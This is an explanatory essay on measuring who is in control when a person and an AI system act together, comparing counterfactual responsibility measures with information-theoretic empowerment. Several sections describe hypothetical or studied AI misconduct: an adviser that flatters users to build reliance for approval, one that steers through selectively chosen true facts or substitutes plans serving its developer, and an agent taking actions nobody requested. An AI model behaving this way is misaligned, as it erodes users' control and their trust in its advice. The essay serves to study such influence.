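# When counterfactual measures of control and empowerment disagree about who is in control

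## What do the two kinds of measure calculate?

A measure of control is a formula that scores how much an agent governs what happens in a situation, usually described by a small causal or probabilistic model. Most such measures belong to one of two families. A counterfactual measure compares what happened with what would have happened if an agent had acted differently or been absent. Empowerment, a quantity from information theory, is roughly the number of distinguishable outcomes an agent could bring about, measured on a logarithmic scale. Philosophers have tied causes to counterfactuals since David Hume in the eighteenth century, and courts still ask whether a loss would have occurred but for the defendant's act. Three computer scientists at the University of Hertfordshire proposed empowerment in 2005 as a general-purpose drive for robots and living organisms.

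Researchers now apply both kinds of measure to AI systems that act alongside a person. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, measures an AI adviser's power by how far its messages can change events from what would have happened if the person had acted alone. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) describes a way to train assistants to increase the influence of a person's own actions. Both kinds of measure are meant to show who has control, but they can give different results for the same person and machine.

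### One small model

Four quantities are enough to compare the measures. A person takes an action $H$, an AI system takes an action $A$, chance contributes $U$ (everything relevant that neither of them chooses), and the three together fix an outcome:

$$Y = f(H, A, U)$$

Any uncertainty about the outcome comes from uncertainty about those three. The AI's action can depend on the person's, and then $A$ has its own equation.

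Intervening on a quantity means replacing the equation that normally determines it with a chosen value and leaving every other equation unchanged. Quantities that depend on it then adjust, while those that normally determine it stay the same. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2018) uses models of this type, in which each equation represents a mechanism and so also describes what would happen in cases that never occurred.

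Suppose a person presses one of eight buttons, $H$, and an AI system chooses one of eight plans, $A$, such as routes for a journey. The outcome $Y$ is the plan that the AI carries out, so $Y = A$. The AI is obedient, so $A = H$, and nothing is random. If we intervene to set $H$ to 5, the AI's equation still holds and plan 5 follows. If the person presses 3 and we instead intervene to set $A$ to 5, plan 5 again follows, but $H$ stays at 3 because the button pressed does not depend on the plan.

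### Scoring what happened

An outcome shows but-for dependence on an action when the outcome would have been different had this one action been different, all else held as it was. The phrase "all else" needs some care. If it covered the AI's actual output, then changing the button from 3 to 5 would leave the obedient AI stuck on plan 3, and the press would count for nothing. What stays as it was is the value of chance and the way the AI responds to buttons. (With a less obedient machine, which behaviour to hold fixed becomes a real choice.)

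But-for dependence fails as a test of causation when an outcome has more causes than it needs. Chockler and Halpern give the example of an eleven-voter election that Mr B wins against Mr G. If the vote is 6–5, each of Mr B's six voters counts as a cause, because any one of them could have reversed the result. If the vote is 11–0, no voter counts as a cause, because Mr B would still win 10–1 if one person had switched.

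Their remedy is to run the test under a contingency, that is, after first changing some other facts. Suppose five of the other ten voters had chosen Mr G. The count would then have been 6–5 and the remaining voter's ballot decisive. The degree of responsibility is

$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

where $k$ is the fewest other changes one needs before the action becomes decisive. At 11–0, $k$ is 5 and each voter scores 1/6. At 6–5, $k$ is 0 and each of Mr B's voters scores 1, while the five who voted for Mr G score 0, because their ballots did not cause his rival's victory. At 1001–0 each voter would score 1/501. These scores are not shares of anything: the six decisive voters have a total of 6 between them, and the eleven unanimous ones a total of 11/6.

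The score also depends on how much of the mechanism the modeller includes. In another of Chockler and Halpern's cases, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first. If she had not thrown, Billy's would have shattered it. If the model includes only the two throws and the bottle, Suzy's degree of responsibility is 1/2, because her throw is decisive only if Billy's is removed. If the model also records whose rock hit, her score rises to 1, because her throw is decisive when we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock missed, which requires no change to what actually happened. Chockler and Halpern suspect that this contingency is unreasonable, because Billy would throw accurately and still miss even though Suzy did not throw. If we disallow it, her score drops back to 1/2. The example is relevant to AI systems because an assistant often does something that the person or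 another program would have done a moment later.

All of this assumes that the facts are known. For an agent who is unsure of them, Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame, which averages the degree of responsibility over the situations the agent thought possible. For example, a firing squad has ten marksmen, only one of them has a live round, and none of them knows who. The marksman with the live round has responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but each has blame 1/10.

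An AI system's behaviour over many occasions usually shifts probabilities and does not flip a single event, and for that one needs a comparison between two whole distributions of outcomes. The counterfactual effect is the total variation distance between the outcome probabilities $P$ under an agent's behaviour and the probabilities $Q$ under a stated baseline, such as the AI being absent or the person acting alone:

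$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_y \left|P(y)-Q(y)\right|$$

This number is also the largest difference between $P$ and $Q$ in the probability of any event. For example, a person alone might take route 1 with probability 0.6 and route 2 with probability 0.4, but with the AI's help take them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The effect is then half of 0.3 + 0.3, or 0.3. The effect is 0 when the two distributions are the same and 1 when no outcome is possible under both.

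Comparing distributions catches effects that averages hide. If a commute always takes thirty minutes without an AI navigator, and takes ten or fifty with equal chance when the navigator is on, the average is unchanged but the counterfactual effect is 1. This is an argument for the approach in *Causal effects based on distributional distances* (Kim, Kim and Kennedy, 2018), which measures a causal effect as the sum above without the one-half. *A fine-grained look at causal effects in causal spaces* (2025) leaves the choice of distance open, and shows that one choice, the difference in means, gives the average treatment effect familiar from medical trials. Total variation has a convenient fixed scale from 0 to 1, but it registers only that outcomes differ, not by how much, so it treats a route that is one minute longer the same as a route that goes off a cliff.

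### Measuring in bits

Empowerment rests on three ideas from the mathematical theory of communication that Claude Shannon founded in 1948. Entropy is the uncertainty about a quantity before anyone observes it:

$$\mathrm{Ent}(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$$

The unit of entropy is the bit, the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. Eight equally likely plans have an entropy of 3 bits, because three yes-or-no questions are enough to pick one out of eight. If the plan is certain in advance, the entropy is 0.

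Mutual information is the amount by which learning one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. Imagine a panel of eight buttons wired to a lamp that turns red for buttons 1 to 4 and green for buttons 5 to 8. Someone out of sight presses a button, each equally likely. Before looking at the lamp an observer faces 3 bits of uncertainty about the button. Afterwards four buttons remain possible, which is 2 bits, so the lamp carried 1 bit of information about the button. The calculation gives the same answer in the other direction. The lamp has 1 bit of uncertainty beforehand and none once the observer knows the button, so the button carries 1 bit about the lamp. In symbols,

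$$I(X;Y) = \mathrm{Ent}(Y) - \mathrm{Ent}(Y \mid X)$$

where the last term is the average uncertainty about $Y$ that remains once $X$ is known.

Mutual information depends on the wiring, and it also depends on the habits of whoever presses the buttons. If that person favours buttons 1 to 4 nine times out of ten, an observer can nearly guess the colour beforehand, and the mutual information falls to about 0.47 bits although nobody has touched the wires. Channel capacity takes the habits out by assuming the best possible ones:

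$$C = \max_{p(x)} I(X;Y)$$

The maximum is taken over every way of distributing the presses, with the wiring fixed. For the lamp, the maximum is 1 bit, which a person reaches by using the red half and the green half equally often. When the wiring is noisy, the best distribution can be hard to guess, but the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, a standard iterative procedure, finds it.

### Scoring what could happen

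An agent's reachable options are the outcomes that can follow at least one of its actions. Counting the actions themselves would not measure the agent's control. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv point out in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* that an agent has no control if its hundred different actions all lead to the same perceived result, but it has two futures to choose from if it can reliably produce two results that it can tell apart.

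In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, turned this thought into a definition. They treated the agent's actions as messages sent into the world and the agent's later sensor readings as messages received, and took the capacity of that channel. For the person at the panel, who can see which plan the AI carries out, the empowerment is

$$E_H = \max_{p(h)} I(\hat{H}; Y)$$

The hat means that the actions are set by intervention. If each action has exactly one result, the formula reduces to the logarithm of the number of reachable options. *Empowerment*, a survey of the field by Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), explains why. Knowing the action leaves no uncertainty about the outcome, so the mutual information is highest when the outcomes are equally likely, and $n$ equally likely outcomes have an entropy of $\log_2 n$. This equality does not hold in general when chance also affects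 the results.

The Hertfordshire group demonstrated empowerment with a robot on a grid. The robot can stay put or step in four directions, so it can reach 5 cells in one step, 13 in two and 61 in five. Its five-step empowerment is $\log_2 61$, about 5.93 bits. When the experimenters added a box that the robot could push and see, its empowerment rose to as much as 7.79 bits near the box, because outcomes with the robot in the same cell but the box in a different place counted as distinct. When the robot could no longer see the box, its empowerment returned to 5.93 bits. Empowerment therefore depends on which outcomes count as distinguishable, and the modeller has to decide that before calculating it.

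Actions have to be set by intervention because mutual information is symmetric. By itself it cannot distinguish an action that produces an outcome from an outcome that prompts an action, or either from a match produced by a common cause. Suppose a shared calendar shows a random number from 1 to 8 each morning. The person reads it and presses the button with that number, while the AI reads it too, ignores the panel and carries out the plan with that number. An observer who logs presses and plans for a year will find a perfect match and 3 bits of mutual information. But if someone reaches over and presses another button, the plan stays the same, so the capacity, which is calculated with the actions set by intervention, is 0 bits. Klyubin and colleagues call mutual information "acausal" and capacity causal, since capacity presupposes complete control over the input. Salge and colleagues are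 stricter about practice, and say that one can compute empowerment from logged data only after ruling out common causes and any influence of the outcome on the action.

Taking the maximum also ignores how the agent actually behaves, which is a drawback for some purposes. Effective empowerment is the mutual information between actions and later states under the agent's actual behaviour, with no maximisation. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* named this quantity and uses it partly because a system that watches a person can sample only what the person does, not what a more capable version of the person might have done. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) adopts the quantity for the same reason, in an assistant that suggests text. The assistant learns to fill in the predictable passages, because typing those gives the writer little influence over where the text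 goes.

Effective empowerment is calculated from behaviour as it occurs, so the calendar problem can return. *Learning to Assist* guards against this by computing the mutual information given the current state of the world. If that state includes the calendar, the person's press no longer varies on any particular morning, and the spurious 3 bits disappear.

Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, describe empowerment, the maximal version, as "being in control" and effective empowerment as "actively exerting control". They give the example of a hiker on a peak from which many trails lead down. A hiker who stays there keeps empowerment high, while one who takes different trails on different days also realises effective empowerment. They trace the distinction to earlier work by Philippe Capdepuy and remark that researchers sometimes conflate the two. Yang, Cakmak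 and colleagues (2025) do so in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. They define effective empowerment from actual behaviour, but illustrate it with two agents in locked rooms, one of whom has a key and scores higher even if it never chooses to use it. Under their definition, an unused key adds nothing to effective empowerment, although it does add to empowerment.

### The obedient AI, worked through

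Let the person at the panel press 3, and let the AI carry out plan 3. The person's scores are as follows.

| Measure | What goes into it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| But-for dependence | Press 5 instead, and the AI obeys | Yes, the plan changes |
| Degree of responsibility | No other change needed, $k = 0$ | 1 |
| Counterfactual effect | Pressing 3 against a baseline of pressing 5 | 1 |
| Reachable options | Plans that some button produces | 8 |
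| Empowerment | $\log_2 8$ | 3 bits |
| Effective empowerment | Person uses all eight buttons equally often | 3 bits |

The counterfactual effect is 1 whichever other button is the baseline, because each of the two distributions puts all its weight on a single plan and the plans differ. Every measure is at the top of its range for this panel, except that effective empowerment would be 0 bits for a person who always pressed 3.

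The same calculation can be run for the AI. If we set $A$ to 5 by hand while the button stays at 3, the outcome changes, so the plan also depends but-for on the AI's action, with degree of responsibility 1. Setting $A$ to each of its eight values makes all eight plans reachable, so the AI's empowerment is 3 bits. It gets this score even though it only copies the button because, as Salge and colleagues note, the maximisation assumes a controller that is free to act, whatever strategy it in fact follows. The two families therefore agree about the obedient AI in that both give the maximum score to the person and to the machine, without identifying a single controller.

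Effective empowerment is the exception, provided that the situation the AI responds to includes the button. Once the button is known, the AI's action never varies, so it carries 0 bits. This seems to match common sense, but the person keeps 3 bits only because the model leaves out why they pressed that button. A model that listed their reasons in enough detail would give them 0 bits as well.

### Events and situations

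Counterfactual scores evaluate what the person actually did, which here was to press button 3. Chockler and Halpern's definition of a cause first requires that the action and the outcome both occurred, so the seven buttons nobody pressed get no degree of responsibility for plan 3. The counterfactual effect also starts from some actual behaviour and measures its distance from a baseline. Empowerment does not depend on which button the person presses. It is 3 bits before they decide, and 3 bits again the next day if they press 7. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classes it as a property of the state, the dynamics of the environment and the available actions, not of the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions).

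If Mr B wins the election 6–5, one of his voters can produce either result with the other ballots fixed, so that voter has 1 bit of empowerment and a degree of responsibility of 1. If he wins 11–0, no single voter can change the result with the other ballots fixed. Each voter then has only one reachable outcome and 0 bits of empowerment, but still has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. The measures differ because the responsibility score allows for changes to other people's ballots that would have made this vote decisive, whereas the empowerment calculation varies only the voter's own ballot.

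The two kinds of measure also treat alternatives differently. Chockler and Halpern say that their definitions deliberately ignore what else the agent could have done, except that some other setting of the action must change the result. One such setting is enough, and more do not raise the score. Empowerment increases with each further distinguishable result and has no upper limit, while a counterfactual effect cannot exceed 1.

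Most measures score either events or situations, but some combine the two approaches. In *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021) start with the but-for test and end with a score for situations. In their example, a robot arm close to an object moves away from it. If the arm had moved the other way, it would have shifted the object, so under the test the retreat is a cause of the object staying where it is. Every available movement passes the test in the same way, so they conclude that, for their purpose, the test can show whether the robot has influence in a given state but cannot single out particular actions. The score they build on the test is the mutual information between the robot's action and the object's next position when the robot acts at random. They prove that this score can never exceed the one-step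 empowerment.

Yang and colleagues combine the two kinds of measure by making a counterfactual comparison between two empowerment scores. They compute a bystander's effective empowerment with an AI assistant present and again with a reference assistant in its place, and call the loss disempowerment. Oberman's measure of an adviser's power is counterfactual in form because it is a total variation distance from a baseline without the AI. But he takes the largest distance over every messaging policy the adviser could adopt, so an adviser that has only ever recommended what the person was going to do anyway can still score high.

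## How can a person keep every option while an AI steers the result?

The simplest case is an AI that only gives advice. Suppose the AI in the eight-plan example recommends a plan, $M$, instead of carrying one out. The person presses a numbered button, $H$, and the panel runs the plan with that number, so $Y = H$. This person always takes the advice, so $H = M$. If the AI recommends plan 3, the person presses 3 and the panel runs plan 3.

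If the AI had recommended plan 5, the person would have pressed 5 and plan 5 would have followed. The outcome therefore shows but-for dependence on the recommendation, with a degree of responsibility of 1. The counterfactual effect of recommending 3, against a baseline of recommending 5, is also 1. (The press is a but-for cause too, so these scores do not rank the AI above the person. They only show that the AI makes a difference.)

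The person's empowerment is still 3 bits. To calculate it, we set the button by intervention, which means deleting the equation $H = M$, the only place in the model where the advice has any effect. This leaves a panel with eight buttons and eight plans, as if there were no adviser. Any other rule connecting advice to choice would also be deleted, so the result would still be 3 bits. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, call the premise behind this the "free choice assumption".

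Both calculations are correct. Empowerment measures only the link from button to plan, which the adviser doesn't change, while the counterfactual comparison covers the whole route from recommendation to button to plan. Empowerment can also measure the adviser's influence. Setting $M$ by hand can produce any of the eight plans, so the AI has 3 bits of empowerment over the plan. But the person's empowerment is still 3 bits, as it was before the adviser arrived.

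### Scores based on actual behaviour

Effective empowerment is calculated from what the person actually does, but this doesn't fix the problem, because a person who follows the AI can get the same score as one who ignores it. Suppose a person always follows the AI, which recommends each of the eight plans equally often. The person then presses each button equally often, and the button determines the plan, so effective empowerment is 3 bits. A person who ignored the AI and chose among the eight plans at random would also score 3 bits, although all the variation in the follower's choices comes from the AI. The follower's score depends on how varied the advice is, so it would drop to 0 if the AI recommended plan 3 every time.

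As with the shared calendar, we can fix this by calculating the mutual information given the recommendation. The follower's button then no longer varies, so the score is 0 bits. To cover partial reliance, we can model a person who follows the AI with probability ε, which we call their reliance, and otherwise picks one of the eight buttons at random.

| Measure | ε = 0 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
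| Counterfactual effect of a different recommendation | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Person's empowerment | 3 bits | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| Person's effective empowerment | 3 bits | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| Effective empowerment given the recommendation | 3 bits | 2.22 bits | 0 bits |

The counterfactual effect equals the reliance, because a new recommendation changes the plan only when the person is following recommendations. The two middle rows do not change.

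Using the bottom row in practice requires a record of the advice. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) estimates effective empowerment from text records of what an agent observed, did and later observed. It tests the method on language models playing games and using websites. The method would give the follower 0 bits if the observations included the adviser's message and 3 bits if they did not.

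A person can also score 0 without deferring to anyone. Wilson and colleagues use an example from football. A player with the ball could send it almost anywhere, but in front of an open goal the wish to score leaves one option, so what they call actual empowerment is small, even though nobody else is controlling the player. Similarly, a person who always wants plan 3, and whose adviser always recommends it, gets 0 bits whether or not the advice has any influence. To find out whether it does, one would have to run a counterfactual test by changing the recommendation to 5 and seeing whether the person still presses 3.

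### Between the intention and the act

So far we have treated reliance as part of how the person chooses. We can also model it as acting after the choice, so that the person forms an intention and, with probability ε, the AI's recommendation replaces it. For example, a driver may intend to take the old road but then, out of habit, turn where the navigator indicates.

This change lowers empowerment. Take two plans, a reliance of 0.5 and an AI that always recommends plan B. If the person intends B, then B happens. If they intend A, it happens only half the time. The best the person can do for the purpose of the calculation is to intend A on two-fifths of occasions, so that A happens on one-fifth. The outcome then has 0.72 bits of entropy. Knowing the intention leaves 1 bit of uncertainty on those two-fifths of occasions and none on the rest, an average of 0.4 bits. The capacity is the difference:

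$$\log_2 1.25 \approx 0.32 \text{ bits}$$

Without the AI, a person choosing between two plans has 1 bit of empowerment, and a person choosing among eight has 3 bits. With eight plans, empowerment falls to 1.40 bits if the person defers half the time to an AI that always recommends plan 8. Every plan remains reachable, since any intention still succeeds at least half the time, so a count of options would not show the loss.

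The two models can produce identical logs of recommendations and outcomes. A person who follows recommendations half the time has full empowerment if they choose whether to follow, and much less if following just happens to them. Which model is right depends on whether the person would have managed to do otherwise at that moment if they had wanted to.

### Reliance that grows with use

Oberman's model of an adviser places reliance after the choice and lets it change over time. His target is the tradition in AI safety known as boxing, which tries to make a system safe by restricting it to answering questions, on the grounds that people can ignore the answers. In each round $t$ there is a situation $x_t$ and a message $m_t$. The probability that some situation $x'$ comes next is a mixture of two cases:

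$$\Pr(x') = \varepsilon_t\,D(x' \mid x_t, m_t) + (1-\varepsilon_t)\,T_0(x' \mid x_t)$$

Here $T_0$ gives the probabilities when the person does what they would have done anyway, and $D$ gives them when the person does what the message recommends. Reliance itself changes according to

$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = (1-\delta)\,\varepsilon_t + \eta(m_t)\,(1-\varepsilon_t)$$

where $\delta$ is the rate at which reliance fades and $\eta(m_t)$ is how strongly a message cultivates it. Flattering and engaging messages have a high $\eta$. The factor $1-\varepsilon_t$ makes growth slow down as reliance nears 1. Oberman's illustration is a person who begins by asking for driving directions, finds that they are usually right, stops checking them, and a year later cannot reconstruct the route alone.

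Oberman measures the person's power and the adviser's power differently. The person's power is their guaranteed value, the most they can secure by their own choices whatever the AI does:

$$W_u(x,\varepsilon) = \max_{\pi}\,\min_{\sigma}\, V_u^{\pi,\sigma}(x,\varepsilon)$$

The person picks a policy $\pi$, the adviser picks the worst possible messages $\sigma$, and $V_u$ is the total, with later rounds discounted, of whatever the person values. The adviser's power is the greatest possible deviation from the person's default:

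$$\mathrm{Dev}(x,\varepsilon) = \sup_{\sigma}\,\mathrm{TV}\!\left(f_x^{\sigma,\varepsilon},\, f_x^{T_0}\right)$$

where $f$ records how much of the discounted time goes to each combination of situation and action. In a single round this deviation is exactly ε whenever the adviser can recommend something other than the default. Oberman proves that as ε rises the guaranteed value never rises, for any goal the person might have, provided that the adviser can recommend anything the person could have done. The AI's gain and the person's loss are now tied to the same quantity, which removes the disagreement found at the button panel.

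However, the result depends on a strong assumption. When guaranteed value is calculated, the person can choose any policy for the rounds on which they act for themselves, but they cannot reduce the number of rounds on which they follow the AI. If they could choose whether to follow, they could refuse every time and secure everything they could have secured alone. So the guaranteed value measures lost control only to the extent that the person could not stop relying on the AI when it mattered.

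Oberman works through a minimal numerical example. In every round, the user does either task A, which is hard and worth 1 to them, or task B, which is easy and worth 0. Alone, they always do A. The adviser earns approval from the user and has two main messages, both of which recommend B. The first is an ordinary answer, which earns an approval of 1. The second cultivates reliance, earning 0.9 and raising the user's reliance, ε, by 1% of the remaining gap to full reliance. The adviser also gets an approval bonus equal to ε every round, because Oberman assumes that reliant users question answers less and rate them higher. Reliance starts at 0, does not fade during a session and returns to 0 when the session ends. The adviser discounts each later round by a factor of 0.95.

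In the opening round, a message that cultivates reliance loses the adviser 0.1 of approval and raises reliance from 0 to 0.01, which is worth another 0.01 in every later round. A 15-round session has fourteen later rounds, and their discounted gains total 0.097, less than the 0.1 lost. A 16-round session has fifteen, and the gains total 0.102. The optimal adviser therefore cultivates reliance in 16-round sessions but never in 15-round ones.

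The extra round creates an incentive but does little harm by itself. The same message sent one round later has only fourteen rounds in which to benefit the adviser, so the optimal adviser sends it once and reliance reaches 1%. If sessions never end, Oberman's formula gives 64 cultivating rounds and a reliance of about 0.47. The person can then guarantee themselves only about 0.53 a round.

These numbers illustrate a mechanism and do not come from data. Oberman calls the growth equation a deliberate caricature. In it, following bad advice never makes the person more sceptical, and that simplification matters a good deal here. The incentive disappears if reliant users do not give higher ratings.

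The example also shows a weakness in some counterfactual tests. A developer might certify that no single message can shift the next step by more than the person's current reliance. This is true of every message under the mixture equation, so messages that raise reliance also pass the test. A message may even recommend exactly what the person was about to do, with an immediate counterfactual effect of 0, while making them more likely to follow the next one. A limit on reliance that the conversation cannot alter protects part of the guarantee, but small effects can still add up. In another of Oberman's examples, the world can enter a bad state that nobody can leave. If reliance is capped at 0.05 and an adviser always pushes towards that state, the person has only an 8% chance of avoiding it for 50 rounds.

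### An adviser that only agrees

Suppose instead that the adviser always recommends A, the task the person was going to choose. The person does A in every round and gets a value of 1 a round, the same as they would alone. But their guarantee is still only $1-\varepsilon$. At a reliance of 0.6, this is 0.4 a round, because an adviser that switched to recommending B would succeed six times in ten.

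Compared with a baseline without it, this adviser has a counterfactual effect of 0. Its greatest possible deviation in a round is 0.6, because that measure also counts the messages it could send. Oberman's overall index of loss is 0, because he credits the adviser with the difference between what the person receives and what they could guarantee themselves. He still counts the lower guarantee as lost control, since the person "could not resist if it stopped."

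That seems right about how exposed the person is to the adviser but misleading about who produced the result. Almost everyone who trusts a competent doctor has a low guarantee in this sense, because the guarantee is the minimum over everything the doctor might recommend, including things no actual doctor would. Oberman accepts this as a normative commitment, in line with the republican idea that people are unfree when someone else could interfere at will. Even so, the AI did not steer this person to task A.

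### A judge who can reach either verdict

An AI could also steer someone who has no habit of following it. In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow describe a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants correct verdicts. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence, so without evidence the judge acquits everyone. The prosecutor chooses what kind of investigation to run but has to report the result truthfully, and the judge knows exactly how the investigation works.

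The prosecutor's best investigation incriminates every guilty defendant and three-sevenths of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, that is 30 guilty people and 30 innocent ones, so an incriminating result means a 50% chance of guilt, which is just enough for the judge to convict. The conviction rate rises from 0 to 60%, although only 30% of defendants are guilty and nobody has lied.

The judge can always give either verdict, so their empowerment over the verdict stays at 1 bit. Their effective empowerment rises from 0 bits when they always acquit to 0.97 bits when their verdicts vary with the reports. The guaranteed value does not reflect the prosecutor's influence either. Before the investigation, the judge was right about 70 defendants in 100 by acquitting them all. Afterwards, the judge is still right about 70, correctly convicting 30 and correctly acquitting 40, and could always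 get the original 70 right by ignoring the reports. Only the comparison with a baseline shows the prosecutor's influence. The counterfactual effect is 0.6 compared with no investigation, and 0.3 compared with a complete investigation, after which the judge would convict only the 30 guilty defendants.

Oberman's model leaves out this kind of influence. The person in the model either follows the message's recommendation or acts without using the message, but never uses what they learn from it to form a new plan. An AI system could influence a user as the prosecutor does, by choosing which true facts to present, even if the user checks every claim.

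### Evidence from real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for loss of control in 1.5 million consumer conversations with the AI assistant Claude, held between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the paper's four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. One language model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest for three risks: that the assistant would distort users' picture of reality, that users would hand it their moral judgements, and that they would hand it decisions or actions involving their values. More than 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human rater's on a four-level scale.

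Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe risk of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development. In many of the serious cases, users asked what to say to a partner or relative and seemed to send the assistant's wording unchanged.

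These figures cover situations that could lead to harm. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user returning to say that a message "wasn't me". They found evidence of distorted action in 0.018% of conversations and of distorted beliefs in 0.048%. Both are probably underestimates, because people who regret taking advice often don't return to the same conversation to say so.

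The study defines control differently from both families of measures. A person is situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically theirs, or their actions do not fit their values. Sharma and colleagues say that this concerns "outcomes, not capacities". In their example, someone asks an AI to draft a public comment on a plan to clear a forest, and submits a draft that misstates their position. That person could have written and submitted a different comment, so their empowerment is intact, but they are disempowered under the study's definition. A counterfactual measure would register that the draft changed what they submitted, but would give the same score to a draft that expressed their views better than they could have alone. Sharma and colleagues are not entirely consistent, since they write elsewhere that the capacity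 to sense, evaluate and respond is what matters.

One finding from the study fits Oberman's assumption that an assistant trained on approval could benefit from deference. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe risk received a higher share of positive ratings than average. But users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a less directive answer to the same question. Conversations in which users showed signs of having acted against their values received a lower share of positive ratings than average.

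### How often people follow advice they can ignore

The rate at which people accept advice overstates their reliance, because some would have made the same choice alone. If a fraction $p$ would have done so, the mixture model predicts agreement at a rate of $\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)p$. Accepting wrong advice is better evidence of reliance than accepting right advice, since fewer people would reach the wrong answer alone.

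Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran experiments in which people could consult an AI system that sometimes gave faulty answers. Kyle Orland's *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*, in Ars Technica, reports that over more than 9,500 trials with 1,372 participants, people accepted faulty reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time. Gizmodo's *Cognitive surrender is a new and useful term* reports that participants accepted correct answers 93% of the time and wrong ones 80% of the time, and that they did not have to use the AI at all. If three in ten people would have made the same mistake unaided, 73.2% agreement corresponds to a reliance of about 0.62.

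People can reduce that reliance when they have a reason to. In the experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants received wrong advice but could always decline to answer. When they were not paid for accuracy, those with the AI answered more questions than those without it and got fewer right. When they were paid for accuracy, they relied on the AI less and overrode it more often. The paper concludes that "what AI changes is willingness, not capacity". This supports treating much of this reliance as the person's choice, which does not reduce their empowerment. But some reliance remained even when it cost people money.

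Other experiments found much less influence. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), 400 people chose a pension portfolio before and after seeing an AI recommendation. Someone who began one unit further from the recommendation than another participant ended about 0.925 units further from it. If everyone had moved the same fraction of the way toward the recommendation, they would have moved only 7.5% of the way. Adding an explanation for the recommendation made no detectable difference.

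In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), about 600 participants decided how to divide a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. They preferred the AI's advice to a human's, but neither changed how they divided the money. This is limited evidence against steering, because the AI had no instructions to argue for giving more or less. If it led some people to give more and others to give less, the changes could have cancelled out.

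There is little direct evidence on whether reliance grows the way Oberman assumes. *Tailored to you* (2026) followed people over repeated sessions with a chatbot and found that they took more of its advice over time. The increase was statistically clear but very small, at 0.08 standard deviations per session. People initially took less advice from versions that personalised their answers than from the ordinary one.

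These results do not support a single value for ε, because pension savers may well differ from people answering test questions. They suggest that reliance is high when a question has a right answer that is tedious to work out, and lower when people already have a preference about their own money.

### Is someone who may refuse in control?

One could accept all of this and still say that the person is in control. The AI only proposes, and the person decides, even if they say yes every time. The experiment that paid for accuracy supports this view, because it shows that some people who go along with an AI could have done otherwise, and would have for a modest reward. Following advice is also often sensible. A traveller who follows a navigator's directions at every turn to a place they chose still controls where they are going.

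A right to refuse helps a person only if they can tell which recommendations to refuse. Suppose a person choosing alone picks a good plan 60% of the time, and an honest adviser would pick one 90% of the time. Suppose also that a quarter of the time, the adviser substitutes a plan that suits its developer and is bad for the person. A person who always follows the adviser still gets a good plan 67.5% of the time, which is better than they would do alone. If they cannot spot the substitutions, their best policy is to keep following as long as the adviser makes them less than a third of the time. They keep every option and are free to refuse, but refusing every recommendation would make them worse off. The judge is in a similar position, since ignoring the prosecutor would not make the verdicts any more accurate.

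Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested how well people identify which of an AI agent's actions to refuse. In the study, 113 participants without a professional software background supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants approved or rejected every action individually. Others first set standing rules for categories such as spending money or deleting things, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

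The people with standing rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still decided case by case. In this group, about 60% of the unrequested actions went ahead (148 in total), and participants had explicitly approved 133 of them. People who reviewed every action could have stopped all the unrequested ones, but they approved about 40%. They also approved most of the actions that the task required, so their refusals were far from random and the veto did restrain the agent. Approval doesn't prove that they were steered, since some may have welcomed the extra help and nothing real was at stake in a simulated day.

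## How does the answer depend on which AI behaviour is held fixed?

So far the person has made the final decision. Suppose instead that the AI is a gatekeeper. The person presses one of the eight buttons, and the AI replaces the plan they chose with plan 5 with probability $q$, whichever button they pressed. Otherwise it runs the plan they chose.

If the gatekeeper always obeys ($q = 0$), it behaves like the obedient AI, and the person has 3 bits of empowerment. If it always replaces the person's choice ($q = 1$), every button leads to plan 5, and the person has 0 bits.

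When $q = 1/2$ we have to find the best way to use the buttons, because empowerment is a maximum. The best way is to press the seven buttons other than 5 equally often and never press 5. Plan 5 then runs half the time, and each of the other seven plans runs one time in fourteen, which gives the outcome an entropy of $1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 7$, or about 2.40 bits. Once we know the button, all that remains uncertain is whether the gatekeeper stepped in, which is 1 bit. The empowerment is the difference:

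$$E_H = \left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 7\right) - 1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 7 \approx 1.40 \text{ bits}$$

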